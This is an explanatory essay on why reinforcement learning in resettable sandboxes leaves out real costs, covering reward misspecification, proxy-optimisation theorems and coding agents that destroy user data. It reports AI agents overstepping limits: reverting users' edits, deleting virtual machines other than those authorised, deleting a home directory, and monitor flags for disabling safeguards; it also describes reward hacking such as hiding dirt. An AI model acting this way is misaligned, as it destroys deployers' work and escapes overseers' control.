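# Why reinforcement learning behaviour changes when real costs are absent in training, and how costs can be put back

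## What is a cost to an agent trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that rates what happened. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that lead to high reward become more frequent. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk. AI companies use it to turn language models, which are programs that generate text, into agents that read files, edit code and run commands on a computer.

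Most of this practice happens where mistakes do no lasting harm. A simulated robot that falls is upright again a moment later, and a file that a coding agent deletes is restored in the next copy of the environment. The deployer, the person or organisation that later puts the agent to work, bears the real cost of what it does, which is a loss of money, data, time or safety. Training usually represents such a loss, if at all, by an artificial penalty, an amount that a designer subtracts from the reward. When the penalty does not match the loss, which can happen in several ways, behaviour that looked fine in training can turn out to be harmful to the deployer.

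### Rewards, policies and updates

Researchers usually describe the learning problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

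The remaining terms, as OpenAI's *Part 1* defines them in its introduction to the field, build on these. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. An episode is one attempt at the task, after which the environment goes back to a starting state. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with the discount applied:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the average return over many episodes. The discount factor, γ, can shrink a late penalty to almost nothing. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that a γ of 0.97 was helpful for simple walking by a humanoid robot. A penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 5% of its nominal size at that setting, and about 37% at 0.99, which they preferred for harder movements.

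A typical algorithm runs the current policy through many episodes and compares each return with a baseline, roughly the average return expected from that situation. If an action led to a better return than the baseline, the update adjusts the policy's parameters to make that action slightly more probable in similar situations. If the return was worse, the action becomes less probable. Over millions of steps, these small changes add up to a skill. The return is the only information about the outcome that the update uses, so if deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer's database produce the same return, the update reinforces or discourages both actions equally.

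The same scheme applies to language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the state as the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), with the reward usually arriving only when the response is complete. For agents that use tools, *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a whole tool call, such as one command, as a single action. It defines the return as a weighted sum over criteria fixed in advance, R = Σ λᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is the score on one criterion and λᵢ is its weight. The main criterion is whether the agent completed the task, and others cover things like following a style guide. Destroying a file lowers the return only if it makes the agent fail one of these criteria.

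### Why agents practise where nothing breaks

Speed is the most obvious reason to train in simulation. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn to walk stably. On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation, which would wear the joints, increase the risk of catastrophic breakage, and require someone to stand the robot back up. Seo and colleagues needed 15 minutes of simulated training on one graphics card, and later ran policies from their simulator on two models of real humanoid robot. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut training time to under one minute on four data-centre processors, though so far only in simulation.

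Safety, like price, is a reason to train in a simulator. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Nan Jiang, 2025) notes that an agent learning in the real system takes actions with real consequences. The people in charge therefore limit what it may try, and sometimes let it learn only from records of past operation. An accurate simulator removes that limit. An agent learning to walk can fall over in thousands of different ways in simulation, and it probably has to in order to learn to avoid them.

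In the robot simulator, an episode ends when any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground. Seo and colleagues reward the robot for moving at the commanded speed and for every step in which it has not fallen. They subtract penalties for a tilted torso, extreme joint positions and jerky control. A fall therefore mostly takes away future reward, and that loss does not represent a cracked casing or an injured bystander. The penalties also start small and grow during training, because heavy penalties at the outset make it harder for the robot to explore. Their size is chosen to help the robot learn and does not track real costs, since a broken gearbox costs its owner the same in the first week as in the last.

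Bohlinger and Peters report falls in fewer than 1% of test episodes, each lasting 20 seconds and including random pushes. At exactly 1%, the robot would fall about once in 33 minutes of such walking. That is negligible in simulation, but the owner of a real robot that cannot survive a fall would have to replace it about every half hour of walking.

Coding agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where actions have no outside effect. The sandbox is often a container, a lightweight enclosure that shares the core of the host's operating system. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model reads files and runs commands in a sandbox, and the training software scores the attempt from signals such as test results and exit codes (numbers that indicate whether a program succeeded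 or failed). The algorithm then updates the model, and the cycle repeats. One unit of the platform, about 160 machines, serves some 3 million sandboxes a day.

The training system of *LEGO-RL* (2026) also gives every trial a fresh sandbox. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells sandboxes, explains that the system must preserve, reset or discard the environment after each attempt, because otherwise one attempt could contaminate another or distort the reward. If a file deleted in one attempt stayed deleted, the next attempt's score would partly measure the earlier mistake. Resets help make the reward informative, so simply abolishing them would not solve the problem.

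Still, a reset removes several of the losses that a mistake could cause. A coding agent with a nearly full disk can run a cleanup command on a directory immediately, or first check what the directory contains. In the sandbox, checking takes a step or two, and an agent that deletes the wrong directory loses at most the reward for that task. The damage doesn't last, because the next episode starts from an intact copy. The files belong to nobody, so no colleague loses a week's work, and the return never includes a bill for recovering the data. On a deployer's machine, the same command could do lasting damage, destroy a colleague's work and lead to a recovery bill.

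Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Leave no Trace* that the usual training procedure assumes a reset after every attempt, although some real tasks are not reversible, and that in practice people end up doing the resetting by hand. They trained a second policy to return the environment to its starting state, and they stopped the main policy when it seemed about to enter a state it could not return from. When a program called Go-Explore solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge by having the emulator jump back to earlier points in the game, critics called this cheating. Jiang argues that resets are fair when an accurate simulator of the target system exists and the policy will come from it, but not when the algorithm must eventually learn in the real system. That seems right about training, but a policy trained fairly with resets may still be used where resets are unavailable.

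Agents can also cause damage outside their sandboxes. Huang and colleagues report that at DeepSeek, an agent's ordinary file search triggered a bug that crashed the core of an operating system, and another agent's command produced endless output that filled tens of gigabytes of storage. Neither agent was attempting sabotage. The operator had to deal with the damage, and such a crash can disrupt other work on the same machine. An agent whose task failed would have missed its reward, but the scoring signals that Huang and colleagues name measure success at the task, not the cost of repairs.

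### How a cost can reach behaviour

An agent's policy is a large set of numbers, and a penalty changes how training updates them, so that the actions leading up to the penalty become less probable. Strictly speaking, the agent never bears a cost, because it loses nothing when it is penalised. After deployment the policy is often no longer updated. A deployer may then lose a month of records while the policy stays the same, unless somebody feeds the event back into training.

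A cost can therefore shape behaviour in only a few ways. The designer can include it in the reward or impose it as a constraint, a limit on expected cost that training must respect while it maximises return. Otherwise, the agent must already have a disposition to avoid the harm. A walking policy that starts from random numbers has no such disposition, but a language model can have one. Its reinforcement learning starts from a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many warnings about deleting things, and developers often add safety training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists, among the standard ingredients, a constraint that keeps the new policy close to a reference policy. So a habit of checking before deleting may survive training even if the reward does not penalise damage. It may also weaken over time if checking slows the agent down and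 the reward favours speed.

Even a designer who thinks about costs can get them wrong in training. There are five kinds of mismatch:

- The reward leaves the cost out. Tests that check whether a program works give full marks to an agent that wiped an unrelated folder along the way.
- The reward includes the cost at the wrong price. In the settings that Bohlinger and Peters adopted, staying upright earns ten times more under one training algorithm than under another, although a fall would damage the robot equally in both cases.
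- The cost is too rare to turn up in training. If one workspace in a million holds the only copy of somebody's data, the agent may never practise in one where a deletion matters.
- The cost arrives too late to count. Bohlinger and Peters found that their policy did not learn to avoid falls when training looked 32 steps ahead, about two thirds of a second, whereas 48 steps were enough.
- Training includes the cost, but the agent does not recognise it at deployment. An agent that learned to spare directories with "production" in their names may empty a live one called "tmp2".

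A simulator can make rare events frequent. Seo and colleagues shoved their simulated robots every one to three seconds in the hardest setting, far more often than any robot should expect on a pavement. But someone must first think of including the shoves, and must also decide how heavily to penalise a fall. The next section calculates how much a wrong penalty distorts a policy.

### The gap between simulated and real scores

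Robotics has a name for the general problem. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance in the real setting. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry the idea over to agents built on large pretrained models and write it as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where π is the policy and ψ is one and the same measure of performance, taken in simulation (s) and in reality (r). (G here is the gap, not the return.) A policy that completes 90% of its tasks in the sandbox and 70% at a customer's office has a gap of 20 percentage points. Some gap is almost unavoidable, since every simulator approximates; *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) treats it as a large number of smaller gaps, one for each physical effect that the simulator fails to reproduce. Liu and colleagues sort the causes by the elements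 of the decision process.

| Source | In a robot | In a language model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Sensor readings are noisy, late or incomplete | Users make typing errors or write in another language |
| Action | Motors respond late or inexactly | Several tools overlap or share a name |
| Transition | Real friction or weight differs from the simulated value | Tools time out or return partial data |
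| Reward | The simulated reward misses part of the real objective | Training counts correct answers but not delay or fees |

A gap between training and deployment can appear even when the reward stays the same. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions changed from English to Chinese. The model often chose the right tool but filled in the values in the wrong language. This is an observation gap, and training on more varied instructions is a natural remedy.

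The subject from here on is the reward gap, the part of the sim-to-real gap that arises because the training reward differs from what the deployer values. Usage of the term varies. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same four-part division to language agents, but its "reward" category covers misleading descriptions that steer an agent towards the wrong tool. Liu and colleagues also include such descriptions, along with the simulator's failure to capture operating costs. They report that reward conditions cause the largest drops in performance in tool-use tests, but those conditions may well include misleading labels, so the finding is weak evidence about missing costs.

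Better simulation does not by itself close the reward gap. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the environment, meaning the states, actions and transitions, from the task, which adds the reward, the starting states, the discount factor and the point at which an episode ends. One environment can therefore be used for any number of tasks with different rewards. A simulator could reproduce every file on a company's servers, and someone would still have to decide whether to deduct 1 point or 10,000 when the agent loses one. The same limit applies to domain randomisation, which robotics engineers often use to deal with uncertain physics by training across a wide range of simulated conditions. Varying the friction of a floor does not determine how large the penalty should be for breaking a vase that stands on it.

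Whether anyone notices a gap between sandbox and deployment performance depends on the choice of ψ. Suppose a coding agent completes 90% of its tasks in both settings, but in deployment it occasionally deletes data permanently. If ψ is the share of completed tasks, the gap is zero. If ψ also subtracts the deployer's losses, the sandbox score is unchanged, because nobody lost anything there, and the deployment score falls by the value of the deleted data.

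## Why does a policy trained on an artificial penalty fail when the real cost differs?

An artificial penalty doesn't have to make a policy fail. A training algorithm receives only numbers, so a deduction of 3,000 changes the policy in the same way whether a company lost $3,000 or a designer typed the figure into a file. If an otherwise accurate simulator deducted the right amount for every mistake, at the right moment and as often as the mistake would do damage in deployment, each policy would have the same expected return in training as in reality. The best policy in training would then also be the best one for the deployer.

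Designers misjudge the size, timing or probability of a loss, or they leave the loss out. Some of these errors don't affect the trained behaviour, while others change it completely. Simple arithmetic often shows which to expect.

### When a check is worth its price

When the coding agent with the nearly full disk checks a directory before running the cleanup command, the check costs the deployer $5 of time. We assume for now that a check always reveals anything valuable. Skipping the check saves the $5 but destroys data worth $3,000 with probability p, so it costs $3,000 × p on average. Skipping is therefore cheaper than checking only if p is below about 0.17%, or one directory in 600.

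Now suppose the penalty for lost data in training is $50, while a check still costs $5. The break-even point moves to 10%, so the best policy under this reward skips the check whenever p is below 10%. For a directory with p = 1%, skipping the check costs an average of 50 cents in training, which is $4.50 less than checking. In deployment, skipping it costs an average of $30, which is $25 more than checking.

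In general, if a check costs c and the data is worth D, the agent should

skip the check only if p < c/D.

An agent trained with a different penalty, D′, applies the threshold c/D′ instead, so it makes the wrong choice only where p lies between the two thresholds. If the penalty is too low, the agent skips checks it should make, and each skipped check costs the deployer pD − c on average. In the example, this reaches $295 for directories where p is just under 10%. If the penalty is too high, the agent makes needless checks, each of which wastes at most $5. A designer who is unsure of the real cost should therefore set the penalty too high rather than too low, at least while the only alternative to skipping is a cheap check.

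The threshold depends only on the ratio between the penalty for the time a check takes and the penalty for lost data. A designer could set the penalty for lost data at the full $3,000 and still get the 10% threshold by setting the penalty for a check's time at $300, for instance by penalizing slow work heavily.

An error in the probability can do the same damage as an error in the price. Say one directory in 1,000 holds valuable data in training, but one in 100 does in deployment, and the agent cannot tell which ones. At the correct price, skipping costs $3 on average in training and $30 in deployment, so the agent learns to skip, which is the wrong choice in deployment. The designer could compensate by charging ten times the real price in training, but would need to know the real probability, which is hard to get from a simulator. Jeen (2024) argues in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*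 that simulators learned from data are always approximate and can be wildly wrong about situations outside that data. The probability is even harder to estimate when losses are rare, a problem covered in a later section.

Delayed losses raise the threshold because the discount factor shrinks the penalty. If the loss is discovered 100 steps after the deletion and γ is 0.97, a $3,000 penalty counts as about $143 when the policy decides, and the threshold rises from 0.17% to 3.5%.

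### Prices that are wrong but harmless, and prices that stop the work

The best policy changes only when the penalty crosses certain values. For example, an agent might meet only two kinds of directory: scratch folders, where p is 0.01%, and users' folders, where p is 20%. At the real cost, it should check users' folders but not scratch folders. Any penalty between $25 and $50,000 trains that policy, so the $50 penalty does no harm here. A rough penalty is good enough when dangerous cases are easy to tell from safe ones, but it causes problems when many cases lie in between.

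Small errors are not always safe, however. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. The training reward mistakenly gives a little for an intermediate state on the way to the goal. The policy with the highest average reward then stays in the intermediate state permanently, because a small reward at every step adds up to more than a rare large one. In the same way, a bonus for each check that slightly exceeded the penalty for checking, perhaps meant to encourage care, could teach a coding agent to inspect the same directory forever.

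A penalty that is far too high can teach the agent to do nothing. Suppose checks are no longer perfect, so that after a check there is still a 0.01% chance that the cleanup destroys something valuable, and that freeing the disk is worth $20. At the real price the remaining risk costs 30 cents, so checking and then cleaning up leaves the deployer $14.70 better off. With a training penalty of $1 million the same risk costs $100, and the best policy is to leave the disk full.

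Published rewards for self-driving cars had the opposite fault. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared three outcomes that almost anyone would rank in this order, from best to worst: a completed trip, a car that stays parked, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation, seven scored the crash higher than the parked car.

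They also worked out how often a car could crash before its reward favoured leaving it parked. This is the cleanup rule again. If a completed trip scores 1, a parked car 0 and a crash −9, driving pays as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. All nine rewards tolerated more crashes per kilometre than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, and the strictest tolerated about 2,000 times as many. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply.)

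One argument for such lenient penalties is that an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn from a realistic penalty that it should not drive at all, and then never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low collision penalty and raising it as the driving improves, until it reaches its true value, based on the risk that people are willing to accept on the road. The walking robots described earlier also trained under growing penalties, but their designers tuned the final size to help learning. Few designers seem to have based penalties on acceptable risk. All eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards said they had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

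### Costs that the reward leaves out

Leaving a cost out of training is the same as setting its penalty, D′, to zero. As D′ shrinks towards zero, the threshold c/D′ grows without limit, so the trained policy never checks, however likely the loss. This may not matter much if the thing left out has no connection with the task, since the agent gains nothing by damaging it. But if the damage saves a step or frees something the agent can use to score higher, training favours the damage.

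Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalised this as a theorem. In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, such as free disk space or the safety of a customer's records. A person's utility, which measures how good a state is for them, rises with every attribute. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources, and each attribute has a lower bound. A robot receives a proxy, a stand-in for the person's utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

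If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If one of these attributes were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would give a higher score, so the state could not have been the best one for the proxy.

One example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. If none of the values can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. A system that maximises a proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The proxy rises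 from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

The main theorem shows that maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, some attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Without the first condition, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

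That proviso matters because, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a lower bound can protect the person, and maximising a proxy may even leave them better off. In the recommendation example, if the system starts with 2 of everything, utility rises from 8 to 14.1. Neth also shows that the condition rules out any utility function with a floor, although proxies can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. This objection applies directly to deployed agents, because a deployer's loss from a deleted database is large but finite.

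Neth proposes a better condition: some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave the person worse off than at the start. Most deployers could judge whether it holds for them. For example, if no amount of free disk space would make up for losing all customer records, a reward that counts free space and ignores the records is dangerous, at least in the long run. Neither result shows how long the decline takes.

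I think the theorem depends most on the assumption that lowering any attribute always frees resources that can raise another. Real tasks only partly fit this assumption. An agent rewarded for passing tests gains nothing by wiping a folder of photographs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will. The assumption does fit checking before deleting, because each check takes time that the agent could spend on work that earns reward.

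Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion from assumptions that suit a language model better. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which are evaluated. It responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designer's real goals, which it has absorbed to some extent. They prove that such an agent puts less effort into the unmeasured aspects than the designer would like, though not necessarily none. For example, two aspects might matter equally, with only one measured and the quality of each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent influenced equally by the evaluation and the designer's goals would then put 80% of its effort into the measured aspect, instead of 50%. Under these conditions, a habit of caution from earlier training would shrink but not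 disappear.

The underlying idea predates AI agents. In 1991 the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that employees with several duties shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. Wang and Huang add that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because tools can go wrong in combination, and 10 tools form 45 pairs while 100 form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs needs its own test, and spending on tests grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the tested share falls towards zero. But this calculation gives every aspect of quality equal weight, and a deployer could cover most of the financial risk by testing the few combinations that can destroy something expensive.

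Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two solutions. The robot can hold every attribute the proxy omits at its present value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Or a person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it includes the attributes that matter most at the time. Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements both solutions require, and suggests stopping when things get worse. That may work for a public policy that declines slowly, but it comes too late when the harm is sudden and permanent, such as the loss of someone's only copy of a file.

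### What happened when researchers trained agents on wrong rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine wrong rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, an Atari game and blood glucose control. They trained agents on each wrong reward, then scored the agents on the reward they had defined as true. Five of the nine wrong rewards led to low true scores.

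The pattern fits the arithmetic above. Four of the rewards contained the right considerations with the wrong weights, and only one of those did harm, though in the Atari game very long training on a wrong weight eventually lowered the true score. The other five replaced a consideration, left one out, or measured it in only part of the system, and four of those did harm. Nine hand-made cases cannot establish a general rate, but they suggest that omitting a consideration is more dangerous than weighting it inaccurately.

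In the glucose simulation, the agent reads a diabetic patient's glucose level every five minutes and sets the insulin dose. The training reward measured the risk to the patient's health and left out money. The true reward was based on the expected cost to a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit caused by low blood sugar and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger neural networks reduced the health risk more than smaller ones, but they used more insulin and their treatment cost more overall. At those prices, an extra unit of insulin pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of an emergency visit by at least about 1 in 4,200. A wealthier patient might well prefer the larger network's treatment, so whether this counts as a failure depends on who pays and what they want.

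Harm often appeared suddenly as the networks grew. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. With small networks, a car merged onto the motorway and slowed the others a little. With larger ones, the car stopped on the slip road, so average speed rose but that car made no progress. Four of the five harmful rewards produced an abrupt change like this, so a trial with a small network could have looked safe.

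In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused three of these simulations and reversed the glucose problem. Their training reward emphasised saving money on insulin, while the true reward was the patient's health. They compared the trained agents with a base policy, an ordinary way of doing the task. They also tried penalising agents for reaching situations that the base policy seldom reaches. The table gives the true scores, with those closer to zero being better.

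| Simulation | Wrong reward alone | Base policy | Wrong reward with the remedy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In every case, training on the wrong reward was worse than not training at all. The remedy recovered about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose control, but only about a fifth in the epidemic, where the training reward left out the political cost of restrictions. These are the best results from several versions and strengths of the remedy, and a designer would normally not know the true score needed to pick the best one.

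The remedy differs from the usual practice with language models, which is to penalise a new policy for choosing different actions from the old one. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses nearly the same actions as the old one, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An agent that skips one check in each of many long tasks could drift similarly.

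In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train agents against the worst true reward that is still correlated with the training reward to a chosen degree. Across five environments, their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Their guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy has visited. Outside those situations, such as in a directory unlike any the base policy has encountered, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

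Adding the missing cost to the reward is the more direct fix. Osei (2026) tested it in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A sensor counts the squares that look clean, so the robot can score by carrying dirt to a bin or by covering it with a rug. When trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two patches and delivered none to the bin. Osei then subtracted 2 points for covering a patch, which earns 1 point, and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt. The robot trained with these penalties covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

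Besides the new penalty, the second robot had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of its training data came from demonstrations of cleaning without hiding dirt. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The correct penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt, but the robot apparently still needed help to discover the longer route of cleaning it up.

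*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) recasts a set of older grid worlds as text and finds that capable language models trained on flawed rewards also exploit them. The paper attributes this to the flawed objective itself and suggests that better exploration would probably not fix it.

Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often did worse on the true reward. The newer *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long projects, finds the reverse. Nearly all the models pass the tests they can see and all do worse on hidden tests, but the stronger models lose less. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues trained larger and larger networks from scratch on a wrong reward, whereas *SpecBench* compares finished models, and the stronger ones are better at working out what a specification is meant to achieve. Hidden tests also measure only whether the software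 works, so an agent could pass all of them after deleting a directory that the software never needed.

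## Do coding agents protect data they could lose freely in training?

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, either on OpenAI's machines or on the user's own computer. In 2025 OpenAI noticed that the models behind Codex tended to destroy users' work in one situation. To add this missing cost to training, it included that situation and rewarded the models for leaving the work alone. The published test scores improved, but in July 2026 a newer model deleted the personal files of some users who had given it full access to their computers.

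### Putting a price on one kind of damage

OpenAI released the first Codex version of GPT-5 in September 2025, after training it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the training aimed to make the model write code in a human style, follow instructions precisely, and keep running tests until they passed. An agent can do all of this and still discard work that its instructions didn't mention.

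OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while the model was working. Many programmers use Git to store successive versions of their code. Git can reliably restore only changes that somebody has committed, or saved as part of a version. Its hard reset command returns the project's files to the last committed version and discards newer edits to them, including the user's. A harmless-sounding request such as "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run this command.

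OpenAI does not explain the tendency, but training conditions may have produced it. When an agent works alone in a sandbox, an unexpected change in a file is probably left over from its own earlier attempt, so reverting to the last clean version is often sensible and nobody loses anything. On a user's machine, the change may be hours of a colleague's work, which reverting could delete.

To correct this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them. In effect, this put a price on an action that had been free. It makes little difference that the price took the form of a bonus. If b is the bonus and x is 1 when the model reverts an edit and 0 when it does not, the model receives

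b(1 − x) = b − bx.

This is equivalent to a fixed reward of b with a penalty of b for reverting. If every attempt at a task includes a conflicting edit, every attempt receives the fixed reward, so it cancels out when the training algorithm compares each return with the average.

As OpenAI describes it, however, the reward depends only on whether the model reverted the edits, not on how valuable they were, so undoing a corrected typing error could reduce the reward as much as undoing a week's work. An agent that left the edits alone but deleted an unrelated folder would still receive the bonus.

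### What the scores measure

OpenAI built a new test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), in February 2026 the company trained the next model in the same way and added instructions to the Codex command-line program for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company had tested and deployed earlier models with prompts telling them to be extra cautious. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data without needing such prompts, while also making them more autonomous. A good argument for this is that a trained habit doesn't depend on somebody including a reminder in the prompt.

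| Model | Published | Avoids destroying data | Avoids it and does the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | December 2025 | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | December 2025 | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | December 2025 | 0.75 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
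| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Across the four models in the December table, the failure rate fell from 34% to 24%. We would expect this drop if the added reward worked, but it is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI gives no score for GPT-5.2-Codex trained without the simulated user. GPT-5.2-Codex also scores only 0.01 higher than the model before it. OpenAI reports neither the number of test cases nor a margin of error, so the difference could easily be chance. And if the earlier model was also trained with a simulated user, we can't learn anything about the effect of that training by comparing the two.

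The rise from 0.76 in December to 0.88 in July is even harder to interpret. The July test measures whether a model can complete a task without overwriting changes and data that the testers planted to trip it up, and the December test may have been easier or harder. The amount of cautious prompting also varied, and OpenAI warns that it scores recent versions of earlier models, whose results can differ slightly from those at launch. Comparisons within one table are safer, but GPT-5.5 may have received cautious prompting that Sol did not, which would explain part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.83.

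The last column is useful because an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 1.00 for avoidance. OpenAI points out that Sol matches GPT-5.5 there, but Sol overwrote data more often, which matters to a deployer. In 100 test tasks, GPT-5.5 did 44 correctly without overwriting anything, failed another 44 harmlessly, and overwrote something in 12. Sol also did 44 correctly and safely, but it failed only 39 harmlessly and overwrote something in 17. The combined score is the same because it counts a harmless failure and an overwrite as equally bad. At the price of $3,000 for lost data used in the cleanup example, Sol's five additional overwrites would cost $15,000.

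Overwriting remained fairly common in these tests even after OpenAI had trained specifically against it. The tasks are designed to induce data loss, though, so the 17% figure does not estimate how often ordinary sessions end in lost data.

### A forecast before release

To estimate how Sol would behave in ordinary coding work, OpenAI used recorded sessions from inside the company. It cut each session off partway through and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue it. Another model simulated the computer, using a copy of the code from that time and a record of how real tools had responded. An automated monitor then read each continuation, including the model's written reasoning, and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

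Both models continued the same sessions, so a difference between them cannot come from one getting harder tasks. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real continuation from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would do so 50% of the time.

The forecast was that Sol would take level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence partly explains the increase, and observed that the effect can be stronger when the instructions emphasise persistence. It also says Sol tends to treat actions as allowed unless they are "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

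In one incident inside the company, a user authorised Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 (simulated computers, each running on a larger one). Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. After the user objected, Sol stopped and acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might have been lost.

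OpenAI describes the absolute rate of such behaviour as low. Its later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 54,218 internal tasks. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135%), and Astra received 34 (0.063%). The flags also cover behaviour such as misusing passwords and disabling safeguards, so the rate of destructive actions alone must be lower. Still, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day with Sol could expect, on average, more than one flag of this severity per day.

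### The deletions of July 2026

OpenAI dated the GPT-5.6 card 9 July 2026. Within days, several developers reported that the model had deleted files and databases without permission. The OECD recorded their complaints in a public list of AI incidents, under the title *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

In the best-known case, Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI company, lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* attributes the loss to a sub-agent, a helper that Codex had started to review its work. During a cleanup, the helper reportedly misread the variable $HOME, which stands for the location of the home directory, and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted much of the directory.

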